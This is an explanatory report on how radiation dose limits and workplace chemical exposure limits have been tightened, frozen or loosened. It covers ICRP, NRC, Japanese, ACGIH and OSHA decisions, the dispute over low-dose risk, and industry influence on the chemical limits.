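The United States did not adopt the 1990 recommendations because, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency, it had just finished a long revision of its own rules and did not want to reopen them. Its legal limit for workers remained 50 mSv. In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP sharply lowered its estimate of inherited harm, which reduced the total estimated harm to workers from 5.6% to 4.2% per sievert, but it kept the 20 mSv limit.

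### The lens of the eye

The limit for the lens of the eye rose before it fell. In 1957–58 the lens came under the same limit as the head and trunk, an average of 50 mSv a year. In 1977 the ICRP set the lens limit at 300 mSv a year because it judged that cataracts formed only above a threshold dose, which workers would not reach at that rate. By 1990 it had halved the limit to 150 mSv.

In April 2011 the commission lowered its limit for the lens of the eye to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with a maximum of 50 mSv in any one year. Studies of bomb survivors, Chernobyl clean-up workers and doctors who operate under X-ray guidance had found clouding of the lens at much lower doses than expected. Earlier guidance had put the threshold for cataracts that impair vision at several grays (for X-rays, one gray equals one sievert), but the new estimate was 0.5 grays. A worker at the old limit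 could reach that dose in a little over three years, compared with 25 years at 20 mSv a year. The commission tightened the limit because the evidence showed that the old one was far too lax for the purpose the commission had set.

### Why doses fell below the limits

ALARA (as low as reasonably achievable) developed from the ICRP's 1950 request to keep exposure to the lowest possible level. In 1958 the NCRP asked for doses "as low as practical". The US Atomic Energy Commission put a version into its rules in 1972. In 1977 the ICRP made ALARA one of three principles, alongside dose limits and the requirement that any use of radiation do more good than harm.

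The 1977 version was a cost-benefit test. The operator adds up the doses of everyone exposed and keeps buying protection until the next improvement costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a regulator values avoiding one sievert of combined dose at $200,000. A $50,000 shield that prevents half a sievert is worth installing because the benefit is $100,000, but a second $50,000 shield that prevents only a tenth of a sievert is not, because the benefit is $20,000. The ICRP never recommended a dollar value per sievert, and in 1990 it conceded that such decisions also involve judgements that no formula can settle. It also introduced dose constraints, which cap the dose from a single source at some fraction of the overall limit.

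ALARA can't be the only reason for low doses. Most employees of the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors were receiving less than 10 mSv a year before the ICRP formalised the principle. Better equipment had also been reducing doses since 1913, when William Coolidge's new X-ray tube began to shorten exposures that had sometimes lasted over an hour. Limits lower doses too, because a firm that must never exceed a limit has to plan for doses well below it.

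The cuts of 1950, 1990 and 2011 followed new evidence of harm, and the cut of 1957–58 was largely precautionary. Regulators did not justify any of the main revisions by saying that lower doses had become easy to achieve. But low doses did affect how far the limits moved. In 1977 the ICRP could point to an average dose of 5 mSv as a reason to leave the limit at 50 mSv. By 1990 low doses had made a cut easier, since a limit of 20 mSv was still four times that average. The reduction in the public limit from 5 mSv to 1 mSv comes closest to making existing practice the rule, although the higher risk estimate would have justified it anyway.

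Lambert gives a less flattering account, in which postwar experts were under pressure to set limits that would not appear to hold back nuclear power and weapons, and the limits often lagged years behind clear evidence of harm. Dose limits do not cover patients, so medicine shows what can happen when ALARA applies without a limit. In 1990 Britain's radiation protection board estimated that hospitals could cut patients' combined dose by nearly half. A later study found that doses for the same examination varied more than tenfold between hospitals.

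### The dispute over low doses

The linear no-threshold model assumes that risk rises in a straight line from zero dose, which allows risks measured in the bomb survivors to be applied to the lower doses in ordinary workplaces. The model was disputed from the start. In 1958 UNSCEAR found that models with and without a threshold fitted the survivors' leukaemia data equally well. A year later a US National Academy committee argued that the experimental evidence favoured a curve. Through the 1960s UNSCEAR and the ICRP treated the straight line as an upper bound on the risk. An American review in 1972 used the linear model to estimate cancer deaths, but most members of the 1980 review preferred a curve that predicted less risk at low doses, as the Institute of Medicine's *The Linear, No-Threshold Model* (1996) recounts.

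In *On the origins of the linear no-threshold (LNT) dogma* (2015) and related papers, the toxicologist Edward Calabrese argues that the geneticist Hermann Muller denied the existence of a threshold in his 1946 Nobel lecture despite knowing of an experiment that suggested one, and that the National Academy's genetics panel later exaggerated the risk. The physicist Jan Beyea disputed this account in a 2016 reply in the same journal. Even if Calabrese is right about the 1940s and 1950s, that does not settle whether the LNT model is correct. The ICRP's 1990 cut relied on cancers in people, most of which had not yet occurred when Muller spoke.

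Jerry Cuttler, a nuclear engineer, makes a more direct case in *Leukemia incidence of 96,000 Hiroshima atomic bomb survivors is compelling evidence that the LNT model is wrong* (2014), which uses data from UNSCEAR's 1958 report to argue for a threshold at about 500 mSv. He and Calabrese also defend hormesis, the idea that small doses are beneficial because they stimulate the body's repair systems. But the 1958 data are a weak basis for a threshold because they covered only the first years after the bombings, used crude dose estimates and included few leukaemia cases at the lower doses. Longer follow-up shows that leukaemia risk rises more steeply as the dose increases, so a straight line probably overstates the risk at low doses, but on such a curve even small doses carry some risk.

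For solid cancers, the survivor data fit a straight line better. *Studies of the Mortality of Atomic Bomb Survivors, Report 14* (Ozasa et al., 2012) covers 86,611 survivors, of whom 10,929 had died of solid cancers by 2003. Its best estimate of the threshold was zero. The lowest dose range with a statistically significant increase in risk was 0 to 200 milligrays, so the data do not show directly what happens at 5 or 10 milligrays.

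Studies of nuclear workers address the objection that the survivors received their doses all at once. The largest is INWORKS, which combines records from France, Britain and the United States. Its researchers took workers' doses from their radiation badges, traced who had died and of what, and compared workers of similar age, sex and background who had accumulated different doses. They ignored the most recent ten years of exposure because solid cancers take time to develop.

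In the 2023 INWORKS update, Richardson and colleagues followed 309,932 workers, 28,089 of whom had died of solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. When they included only doses below 100 milligrays, the estimated increase per gray roughly doubled but became less certain. In an earlier INWORKS analysis, Leuraud and colleagues (2015) found that the death rate from leukaemia rose by about 300% per gray, based on 531 deaths.

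These results count against the idea that spreading out a dose makes it harmless, but the effects are small. At 52% per gray, a worker with a total dose of 20 milligrays would have a solid cancer death rate only about 1% higher than with no dose. A slight difference in smoking between groups could produce an effect of that size, and the researchers did not have smoking histories for most workers. To check for this, they left out lung cancer, which changed the result only modestly. Early badges were also inaccurate, particularly for neutrons. When the researchers included only workers hired in later years, who had better records, the estimated increase in risk per gray was larger.

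In Commentary 27 (2018), the NCRP reviewed 29 studies of people exposed to radiation. It judged that 20 gave at least some support to the linear model, five gave none and four were inconclusive. It concluded that no alternative was more practical or prudent for radiation protection. This is a weaker claim than saying the model is exactly right at every dose.

The workers' limit depends much less on this dispute than either side's rhetoric suggests. Someone who received the limit of 20 mSv every year from age 18 to 65 would accumulate 940 mSv, well within the range where cancer is more common among both the survivors and the nuclear workers. The model matters most for the public limit and for ALARA, which came under renewed challenge in US policy in 2025 and 2026. If there were a threshold at a lifetime total of 100 mSv, a worker at the limit would pass it in just over five years, but there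 would be no health reason to spend money reducing another worker's dose from 2 mSv a year to 1.

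## When have radiation limits been loosened?

Regulators have loosened radiation limits several times, usually for an emergency or a particular group of people, and mostly without changing the main annual limits. Japan allowed higher doses after the 2011 Fukushima accident and withdrew some of these allowances within a year. The United States kept its limit of 50 mSv a year for workers when the ICRP lowered its recommended limit to 20, and since 2025 the US government has been dismantling ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Regulators had not found radiation to be less harmful than they thought in any of these cases.

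### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's limit for emergency workers was 100 mSv, which staff near the damaged reactors could reach within hours. On 14 March the government raised it to 250 mSv for this accident so that experienced people could keep working. That was half the dose international guidance accepted for work to prevent a catastrophe. Six workers exceeded the new limit, one of them receiving nearly 680 mSv, mostly from inhaled radioactive iodine.

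The government restored the 100 mSv limit for most newly assigned workers in November 2011 and for nearly everyone else in December, when it declared the reactors stable. About 50 specialists kept the higher limit until April 2012. The loosening ended with the emergency, but it set a precedent. Since April 2016, Japanese rules have included a 250 mSv limit in future serious accidents for trained workers who agree to it.

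The limit for schoolchildren caused much more anger. In April 2011 the education ministry allowed schools in Fukushima to use their playgrounds normally if the radiation outdoors was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. It worked back to this figure from 20 mSv a year, assuming that a child spent eight hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden house that let in 40% of the radiation:

3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 mSv

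The ordinary limit for the public was 1 mSv a year. One of the prime minister's radiation advisers resigned in protest, and parents demonstrated in Tokyo. In May the ministry adopted a target of 1 mSv a year at school and offered to pay for removing contaminated topsoil. In August it lowered its guideline from 3.8 microsieverts an hour to 1. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first allowed for a child's exposure all day and the second only for exposure at school, but the change was still a large tightening. Public pressure prompted it, and cleaner playgrounds made it possible.

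The government also used 20 mSv a year to decide which areas to evacuate, and later to decide when people could return. This criterion is still in force. The ICRP recommends choosing a level between 20 and 100 mSv during an emergency and between 1 and 20 mSv during recovery, preferably towards the lower end. Japan chose the highest figure in the recovery range, with 1 mSv as a long-term goal. In 2013 its nuclear regulator also recommended judging residents' exposure from personal dosimeters, which usually give lower readings than estimates based on radiation in the air. More homes can meet the criterion with this method, though a dosimeter is also a better guide to the dose a person receives.

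A serious argument for tolerating 20 mSv was that evacuation also kills people. Cuttler and Hannum (2017), in *Current radiation protection limits*, put premature deaths among Fukushima evacuees at about 1,500. They believe low doses of radiation are beneficial, but the argument does not depend on that, because moving a frail hospital patient can be more dangerous than a small increase in cancer risk many years later.

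Food limits only became stricter. Before the accident, Japan had no limit for radioactive caesium in domestic food, though it had limited imports to 370 becquerels per kilogram since Chernobyl. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 17 March 2011 the health ministry set provisional limits of 500 for most foods and 200 for milk and drinking water, intended to keep a person's dose from caesium in food below 5 mSv a year. In April 2012 it lowered that dose to 1 mSv and the limits to 100 for most foods, 50 for milk and baby food, and 10 for drinking water.

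The ministry said that food within the provisional limits had been safe and it wanted to provide further reassurance. Its survey of typical diets in late 2011 had found that people in Fukushima were receiving only about 0.02 mSv a year from caesium in food. The health benefit of the new limits was therefore small, but so was the cost to most farmers, because little of their food now exceeded 100 becquerels per kilogram.

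### Why the United States kept 50 mSv

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses America's civilian reactors and many other uses of radioactive material. It finished rewriting its radiation rules in 1991, shortly after the ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers. The NRC adopted the ICRP's public limit of 1 mSv a year, first published in 1985, but kept its own limit of 50 mSv for workers. In a history of its rules included in a 2026 proposal, the NRC gives "regulatory experience" as a reason for keeping the worker limit, besides the reluctance to reopen a finished revision.

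Over the next 25 years, the NRC had time to bring its rules closer to the ICRP's but chose not to. Its staff recommended the change in 2008, but in 2012 the commissioners refused to let them prepare a case for a lower worker limit. In 2014 the NRC requested comments on other changes and received 90 individual responses and about 3,000 form letters. Most commenters opposed the revision, largely because they doubted that its safety benefits would justify the cost. The NRC abandoned the work in December 2016, saying that its existing rules gave adequate protection.

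This was a freeze rather than a loosening, since nobody was allowed a higher dose. But the ICRP's estimate of the risk of fatal cancer from a year at 50 mSv had risen from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500.

According to the NRC, American workers rarely approach even a small fraction of the limit, thanks to precautions generally based on ALARA. The practical effect was therefore smaller, and ALARA provided much of the protection that would otherwise have required a lower limit.

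The NRC also kept its limit of 150 mSv a year for the lens of the eye, although the ICRP cut its own limit to 20 mSv and the NCRP recommended 50. The NRC calls the new findings preliminary and points out that 150 mSv is less than half the ICRP's new threshold for cataracts, 500 mSv. But the NRC is comparing one year's dose with a threshold that the ICRP also applies to doses accumulated over many years.

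### The American rules in December 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose carries some risk, and on ALARA, the principle that doses should be kept as low as reasonably achievable. He also told it to consider "determinate" limits. If the rules relied entirely on such limits, a company would mainly have to show that doses were below a fixed figure. The order set a goal of expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

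The Energy Department, which has its own safety rules for its laboratories and nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). On 15 July 2026, the NRC published a proposal to do the same.

The president's order required the NRC to finalise its rules within 18 months. In March 2026 officials said they were on track to meet the 23 November deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By July, however, a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, gave 31 December as the expected date for the radiation rule, and its September edition moved the date to 17 February 2027. On that schedule, the old rules still apply in December 2026, and NRC-licensed power plants and hospitals must still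 practise ALARA.

| Subject | Existing rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 mSv a year, with rare exceptions | The same, but up to 100 mSv in a year if the worker has enough unused allowance |
| Public | 1 mSv a year; exceptions up to 5 mSv | 1 mSv a year; exceptions with no fixed maximum |
| Dose rate in areas open to the public | 0.02 mSv in any hour | No hourly limit |
| Dose to the public from radioactive releases | 0.1 mSv a year for air emissions | 0.25 mSv a year |
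| People caring for a hospital patient treated with radioactive material | 5 mSv; 20 mSv or more with an exemption | 20 mSv for each course of treatment |
| People caring for such a patient after discharge | 5 mSv | 50 mSv for each course of treatment |
| Duty below the worker and public limits | ALARA | Set precautions at specified doses |

The NRC also plans to raise the dose limits in the guidance it uses to judge reactor designs. For certain accidents, a designer must currently show that someone near the plant would receive no more than 25 or 63 mSv, depending on how likely the accident is. The new limit would be 100 mSv for all of these accidents.

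The change for workers would let them use allowance left over from earlier years. An employer would add up a worker's doses for the current year and the previous four, then subtract the total from 250 mSv, five times the annual limit. The worker could then receive some of the remainder, as long as the dose for the year stayed within 100 mSv. Someone who had received 10 mSv in each of the past four years and nothing yet this year would have 210 mSv unused and could receive the full 100 mSv.

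Employers can already exceed the annual limit through a procedure called a planned special exposure. But they must first establish the worker's lifetime dose, and the extra doses may not exceed five times the annual limit over the worker's life. No employer has reported using the procedure since the NRC created it in 1991, which the NRC attributes to the paperwork. Under the new procedure, employers would have to establish the worker's dose for only the past five years. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy would be excluded.

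The American rule would partly bring back the 1958 system, which the ICRP dropped in 1977. The ICRP's current recommendation also averages doses over five years, but it limits the average to 20 mSv a year and the dose in any single year to 50 mSv. The American rule would allow an average of 50 mSv a year and a maximum of 100.

### What would replace ALARA

The NRC calls its replacement a "graded approach to dose management". Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those who might receive more than 5 mSv, as existing rules already require. The American Institute of Physics points out that companies would no longer be expected to reduce doses below the limit as far as they reasonably could.

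The NRC plans to advise companies that they may compare costs and benefits when deciding on further precautions. It suggests valuing each person-rem avoided (10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten people) at $5,200, so a company could leave out a $10,000 shield that would spare ten workers 1 mSv each. Companies now generally use much higher values, according to the NRC, so those that adopted the suggested figure would probably buy less protection. For members of the public, a company could skip the calculation if it expected their dose to be below 0.25 mSv a year.

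The higher limit on radioactive releases would also be less firm than the old one. A plant that exceeded 0.25 mSv would have to consider ways of reducing its releases, but if those measures cost too much, it could propose its own higher figure, up to the public limit of 1 mSv. The NRC estimates that 70 years of exposure at 0.1 mSv a year adds about 3.5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people, and at 0.25 mSv a year about 8.7. About 2,000 of those 10,000 people would die of cancer anyway.

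Existing plants have little need for this change. When the US Environmental Protection Agency considered the present limit on air emissions, it drew on studies of 412 facilities and found none above 0.1 mSv a year. The change may mainly benefit reactors not yet built. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters he expected no major changes at large existing plants, but said companies designing smaller reactors could move faster.

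### Evidence, cost and policy

The NRC still considers a linear relationship between dose and risk the best available basis for its rules, and it did not conclude that low doses are safe. It rejected a system based entirely on determinate limits because it found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer, and a 2020 analysis it cited suggested that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. It objects to how people have applied ALARA, because in its view "reasonably achievable" has come to mean that a company must use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the benefit.

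The NRC had rejected the same complaint in 2021, when it denied petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model, remove ALARA and raise the worker limit to 100 mSv. Supporters of the petitions objected to the cost of ALARA, and the NRC replied that the rule required only reasonable measures. It still says so in the 2026 proposal, but adds that companies cannot tell when they have done enough and that inspectors may enforce the rule inconsistently. It also cites evidence that cells adapt to low doses, while acknowledging that scientists have known about the uncertainty at such doses for decades. The most obvious change since 2021 is the president's order, so if the proposal becomes law in its present form, it will be erosion as well as loosening.

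Supporters have a reasonable case that ALARA is too vague. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the industry's main complaint is that "reasonable" is subjective and has led to requirements that safety does not justify. A company that spends $50,000 to avoid a dose when avoiding it is valued at $5,200 might save more lives by spending the money elsewhere. The NRC considered only clarifying the rule but thought this would not solve the problem.

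The expected savings are small, however. The NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry and another $1 million for regulators. These figures leave out benefits the NRC could not quantify, so they may miss much of the value to developers of new reactors. Even so, they provide little evidence that ALARA is a major burden on existing plants.

Critics object to both the reasons for the change and its likely effects. Chanese Forté of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that regulation should follow scientific evidence, not the wishes of the president and of companies that stand to profit. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, pointed out that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. When a member of Congress asked for more time for public comment, the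 NRC (2026) replied that 45 days was enough.

In its press release, the NRC defended the proposal by saying the dose limits are "well below levels associated with known health effects". This claim is hard to accept for the worker limit. A worker at the limit would accumulate 100 mSv in two years, and the INWORKS study found higher cancer death rates among nuclear workers even when it included only accumulated doses below about 100 mSv. In the proposal itself, the NRC also places any possible threshold for health effects well below the annual worker limit.

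Whether doses will rise depends mainly on what employers do. The NRC told McDermott that it was relying on the remaining standards and on industry practice, and companies may keep their present programmes. But companies developed those programmes under a legal duty to reduce doses, and a new reactor company would have no existing programme to keep. The first evidence should come from the Energy Department's sites, which have already dropped ALARA.

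## What happened to chemical limits in the workplace?

American law differs more from the recommended limits for workplace chemicals than from the ICRP's limits for radiation. A private American association publishes a list of limits for chemicals in factory air, which it revises every year and has made much stricter. The US government copied most of its own list from the 1968 edition and has changed few of its limits since.

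### Two lists from one source

The private association is the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), founded in 1938. Despite its name, it has no formal ties to the government. Its first members were public officials who inspected workplaces, and academics and industry consultants soon joined them. In 1942 an ACGIH subcommittee collected limits for 63 substances from state agencies and warned readers not to treat them as safe. Its 1946 list covered 131 gases, vapours, dusts and fumes, plus 13 mineral dusts. ACGIH issued it "with the definite understanding that it be subject to annual revision", according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011).

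ACGIH now calls these figures threshold limit values. They are concentrations at which it believes nearly all workers can be exposed day after day without harm. Most are averages over an eight-hour day, in parts per million of air (ppm) or milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³). Some are ceilings, which the concentration should never exceed, so a ceiling of 5 ppm is stricter than an average of 5 ppm.

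The early limits had little evidence behind them. West Germany adopted ACGIH's values in 1955. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) reports that German experts later reviewed 150 of the country's limits and found that fewer than one in ten were based on enough animal tests and workplace experience.

In 1970 Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and briefly allowed it to turn existing standards into law without the usual hearings. OSHA adopted about 400 limits in 1971, mostly from the 1968 list of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). After that, every change required a full rulemaking, with published evidence and public hearings, and often led to a lawsuit. Over the next 18 years OSHA completed 13 rules, covering 26 substances. ACGIH could change a limit with only a committee's vote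 and its board's approval. By 1987 it had stricter limits than OSHA for 234 substances and had added limits for 168 others that OSHA did not regulate (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*, 1991).

ACGIH usually tightened a limit in several steps. Its limit for formaldehyde fell from 10 ppm in 1946 to 0.3 ppm in 1992, according to *Identifying an indoor air exposure limit for formaldehyde*. One step kept the limit at 5 ppm but changed it from an average to a ceiling.

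### Benzene

Benzene is a solvent and a component of petrol. It damages the bone marrow, where blood cells form, and causes leukaemia.

| Date | List | Limit (ppm) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ACGIH | 100 | Compiled from earlier lists |
| 1947 | ACGIH | 50 | No published reason |
| 1948 | ACGIH | 35 | No published reason |
| 1957 | ACGIH | 25 | Later explained as preventing serious blood changes |
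| 1963 | ACGIH | 25, as a ceiling | The same |
| 1971 | OSHA | 10 | Copied from a 1969 industry consensus standard |
| 1977 | ACGIH | 10 | Suspected cause of leukaemia |
| 1978 | OSHA | 1 | Leukaemia in workers; struck down in court |
| 1987 | OSHA | 1 | Estimated leukaemia risk |
| 1997 | EU | 1, after a transition at 3 | Cancer |
| 1997 | ACGIH | 0.5 | Leukaemia |
| 2022 | EU | 0.2 from April 2026, after a transition at 0.5 | Chromosome damage in workers, adjusted for feasibility |
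| 2024 | ACGIH | 0.02 | Leukaemia and blood damage at lower exposures |

ACGIH did not publish reasons for its limits until 1962, so the causes of the early cuts are hard to establish. It was slow to act on the risk of leukaemia from benzene. Wilhelm Hueper, a specialist in occupational cancer, had judged in 1942 that benzene almost certainly caused the disease. ACGIH first proposed an average limit of 10 ppm in 1968 and did not adopt it until 1977.

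OSHA began with a lower limit for benzene, 10 ppm, because it took the limit from the American National Standards Institute instead of ACGIH. In 1977, after studies found leukaemia among exposed workers, OSHA tried to impose an emergency limit of 1 ppm, and in 1978 it made 1 ppm the permanent standard. Its policy was to set the limit for a carcinogen at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet when nobody knew a safe level. OSHA had not estimated how many cases of leukaemia a cut from 10 ppm to 1 ppm would prevent.

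The American Petroleum Institute sued, and in July 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against OSHA. No single opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that the law required workplaces to be safe but not risk-free. OSHA first had to show that the existing limit left workers at significant risk and that a lower one would reduce it. Stevens considered a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer clearly insignificant, but wrote that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that this requirement made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

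The ruling made provisional limits much harder to revise. OSHA had adopted its 1971 limits without showing that any of them was justified, but now had to prove each limit inadequate before lowering it.

In September 1987 OSHA again set a benzene limit of 1 ppm, this time with the risk estimate that its 1978 limit had lacked. It calculated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. Workers had waited nine years for the same limit. Some relevant evidence had existed before 1978. Castleman and Ziem report that during OSHA's 1977 hearings Dow Chemical withheld findings of chromosome abnormalities in workers exposed to less than 10 ppm, and that the researcher resigned in order to release them.

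The remaining risk of 10 in 1,000 was still ten times the level Stevens had suggested a reasonable person might find significant. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it considered that the lowest feasible limit.

In 2018 the EU's scientific advisers recommended a limit of 0.05 ppm for benzene, and European legislators chose one four times as high after considering what industry could achieve. Even so, American law now allows five times as much benzene as EU law and 50 times as much as ACGIH recommends.

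### Vinyl chloride, lead and beryllium

OSHA's limits have sometimes been stricter than ACGIH's, but only for a few substances, including benzene, lead, and vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic.

| Substance | ACGIH | OSHA | EU | Main evidence for the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (ppm) | 500; 200 in 1971; 5 in 1977; 1 in 1999 | 500 in 1971; 1 in 1974 | 3; cut to 1 by a 2017 directive | Liver cancer in workers and animals |
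| Lead (mg/m³) | 0.15 in 1946; 0.20 in 1957; 0.15 by 1973; 0.05 in 1995 | 0.20 in 1971; 0.05 in 1978 | 0.15; cut to 0.03 by a 2024 directive | Harm at lower levels of lead in the blood |
| Beryllium (micrograms per m³) | 2 in 1959; 0.05 in 2009 | 2 in 1971; 0.2 in 2017 | 0.2 from July 2026, after a transition at 0.6 | Lung disease below the old limit |

ACGIH could have cut the vinyl chloride limit much earlier. In 1966 it announced that it was considering a limit of 50 ppm, largely because Dow's own toxicologists had found effects in animals at 100 ppm. At a meeting with fifty company representatives, Herbert Stokinger, the chairman of ACGIH's committee, was told that 50 ppm might be too low. The committee took a Dow toxicologist's advice and put off the change to wait for more experience. In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals developed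 the same tumours at 50 ppm. OSHA cut its limit to 1 ppm that year. The industry met the new limit and soon resumed its growth, so fears about the cost had been exaggerated.

The limit for lead has moved in both directions. ACGIH raised it in 1957, explaining that urine tests of workers exposed to 0.15 mg/m³ had not indicated harmful exposure, but it gave no reference. In later editions, it added that many industries had found 0.15 hard to achieve. The increase was probably erosion, and ACGIH reversed it under pressure from an international commission on occupational health.

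OSHA's beryllium limit stayed frozen at 2 micrograms for 46 years after the agency adopted it. OSHA proposed halving the limit in 1975 but never finished the rule. The eventual cut was easier because the main American producer and the steelworkers' union had jointly proposed the new figure.

### The update of 1989

By the late 1980s the growing gap between the two lists had become embarrassing for OSHA. Revising one substance at a time was too slow, so in 1987 OSHA's director, John Pendergrass, decided to update hundreds of limits in one rule, using ACGIH's latest list.

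This choice excluded much of the government's own research. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), whose legal role was to advise OSHA, had six weeks to comment on the proposed limits. It submitted more than 4,000 pages and argued that 98 of the limits were too weak. NIOSH had recommended its own numerical limits for 50 of these substances, and OSHA's final limit was higher for all 50, typically by a factor of 2.5. NIOSH admitted, however, that some of its figures were out of date. OSHA also left out 42 substances that NIOSH wanted regulated, because ACGIH had not evaluated them.

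The final rule, issued in January 1989, comes closest to providing a count of changes across a whole list. It covered 428 substances. OSHA lowered the limits for 212 of them, set first limits for another 164, left 51 unchanged and raised one. It did not consider a further 168 substances already in its tables (OSHA (1993)). Of about 430 older limits, OSHA therefore lowered roughly half, raised one and left the rest alone. These changes mostly reflect differences between ACGIH's 1968 and 1987 lists, so the count misses any limit that ACGIH raised and then lowered again in between.

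The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the rule. Other industry groups sued over limits they thought too strict, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued over limits it thought too weak. In July 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the entire rule after applying the Supreme Court's benzene test to each substance separately. OSHA had described the harm each chemical could do, but for most it had not shown how large the risk was at existing exposures or that the affected industries could meet the new limit.

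The court also struck down limits that nobody had challenged. Seminario, the AFL-CIO official quoted by Multinational Monitor (1992), did not think the reasoning was incorrect but called the outcome "extreme and unfortunate" and wanted the uncontested limits to stay. The government let the ruling stand, and OSHA resumed enforcing the older limits on 22 March 1993 (NOAA, *Introduction to Occupational Health*). Some states that run their own safety programmes kept the 1989 limits.

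This loosened the limits that had been lowered for 212 substances, and no new evidence about the chemicals explained the change. It was therefore erosion, on a larger scale than any company achieved by lobbying over a single limit. It happened because a court demanded stronger evidence for new limits than anyone had produced for the old ones.

### Did the limits protect health?

ACGIH's limits fell so often that critics began to ask whether the earlier ones had protected anyone. Stokinger maintained that workers exposed at or below the limits had suffered no serious health effects in more than 40 years. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested this kind of claim against the studies ACGIH had cited.

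ACGIH's 1976 documentation covered 488 chemicals, and for 225 of them it relied at least partly on human experience. Roach and Rappaport collected about 80% of the published human studies it cited. They excluded studies with doubtful exposure measurements, unclear numbers of people, or uncertainty about who had suffered the effect the limit was meant to prevent. This left 158 groups of people exposed to 70 substances. They then did the same for the 1986 documentation, looking only at people exposed at or below the limit.

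| | 1976 documentation | 1986 documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 158 | 72 |
| Share affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| Variation in limits associated with reported exposures | 26% | 61% |

An effect on one worker in six or seven is hard to reconcile with protecting nearly all workers. ACGIH had set a limit of 50 ppm for butyl alcohol, a solvent, yet in one of the studies it cited, 25 ppm irritated the eyes, nose and throat of most of the ten volunteers. In a factory where exposure to a chlorinated oil was a tenth of the limit, seven of 14 workers had chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. Roach and Rappaport checked 28 limits from the 1976 list in detail and found that, for 21 of them, earlier studies had reported harm below the limit.

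If a limit marks the point where harm begins, exposure at twice the limit should affect more people than exposure at half of it. The 1976 data showed no such relationship, and the 1986 data showed a weak one. However, the limits tended to be within a factor of two of the average exposure in the studies. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had mainly chosen levels it thought industry could achieve. Stokinger had said something similar in 1968, when he praised limits based on industrial experience as "realistic" because they avoided large safety factors and "wasteful over-engineering".

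Some of these figures are weaker than they look. Half the groups had about ten people or fewer, and many of the effects were passing irritation. The 17% also depends heavily on one group of 1,182 workers who handled the explosive tetryl. Only 4% of them were affected, and without them the share rises to 27%. We would expect some correlation between limits and exposures even if limits were based entirely on health, because factories already keep mercury at much lower concentrations than acetone. The reports of harm below the limits are stronger evidence than that correlation.

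If Roach and Rappaport were right, ACGIH's limits started at levels industry could already meet and fell as controls improved. That would explain the long run of cuts even if some chemicals proved no more dangerous than expected.

### Evidence from companies

Castleman and Ziem judged that unpublished information from companies had been important in setting ACGIH's limits for 104 of its nearly 600 chemicals. For 15, it was the only evidence cited. Some of this information had reached the committee by telephone, and much of it was no longer available to check.

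From the early 1970s, employees of Dow and DuPont also drafted the case for limits on their own companies' products. A DuPont employee drafted the one for dimethyl sulfate, a suspected carcinogen that only DuPont made in the United States. In 1977 the committee chose a limit of 0.1 ppm, ten times the German limit.

Several limits went up:

- Arsenic: ACGIH raised the limit fivefold in 1948, the year British researchers reported high rates of lung and skin cancer at an arsenic factory. It gave no reason at the time.
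- Lead compounds in petrol: On 1 April 1968 a DuPont employee told the committee that workers exposed above the limits had roughly normal levels of lead in their urine. Within two days the committee had decided to raise the limits for two compounds, by a third for one and by half or more for the other.
- Trimethyl phosphite: ACGIH raised the limit from 0.5 to 2 ppm in 1982, after Mobil reported no eye damage in 179 workers with measured exposures.

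The arsenic change looks like erosion. The last of the three changes had better support and may have been a justified loosening. But Castleman and Ziem chose their detailed cases to illustrate corporate influence, so the cases don't show how often that influence changed a limit. A limit based on company data may still be correct.

ACGIH had few sources of data other than companies. Before the 1970s the government did little research on workplace chemicals and had no general power to inspect factories, while companies had both the exposed workers and the laboratories. In 1969 Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution of data "pathetic". In the late 1980s the committee had a budget of about $30,000 a year, which mostly paid for travel and hotels.

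According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, ACGIH insisted that both critiques were inaccurate. ACGIH listed the companies' representatives as consultants without an official vote, and held that the full committee was responsible for every limit. Castleman and Ziem considered this misleading because the consultants wrote the documents that others voted on.

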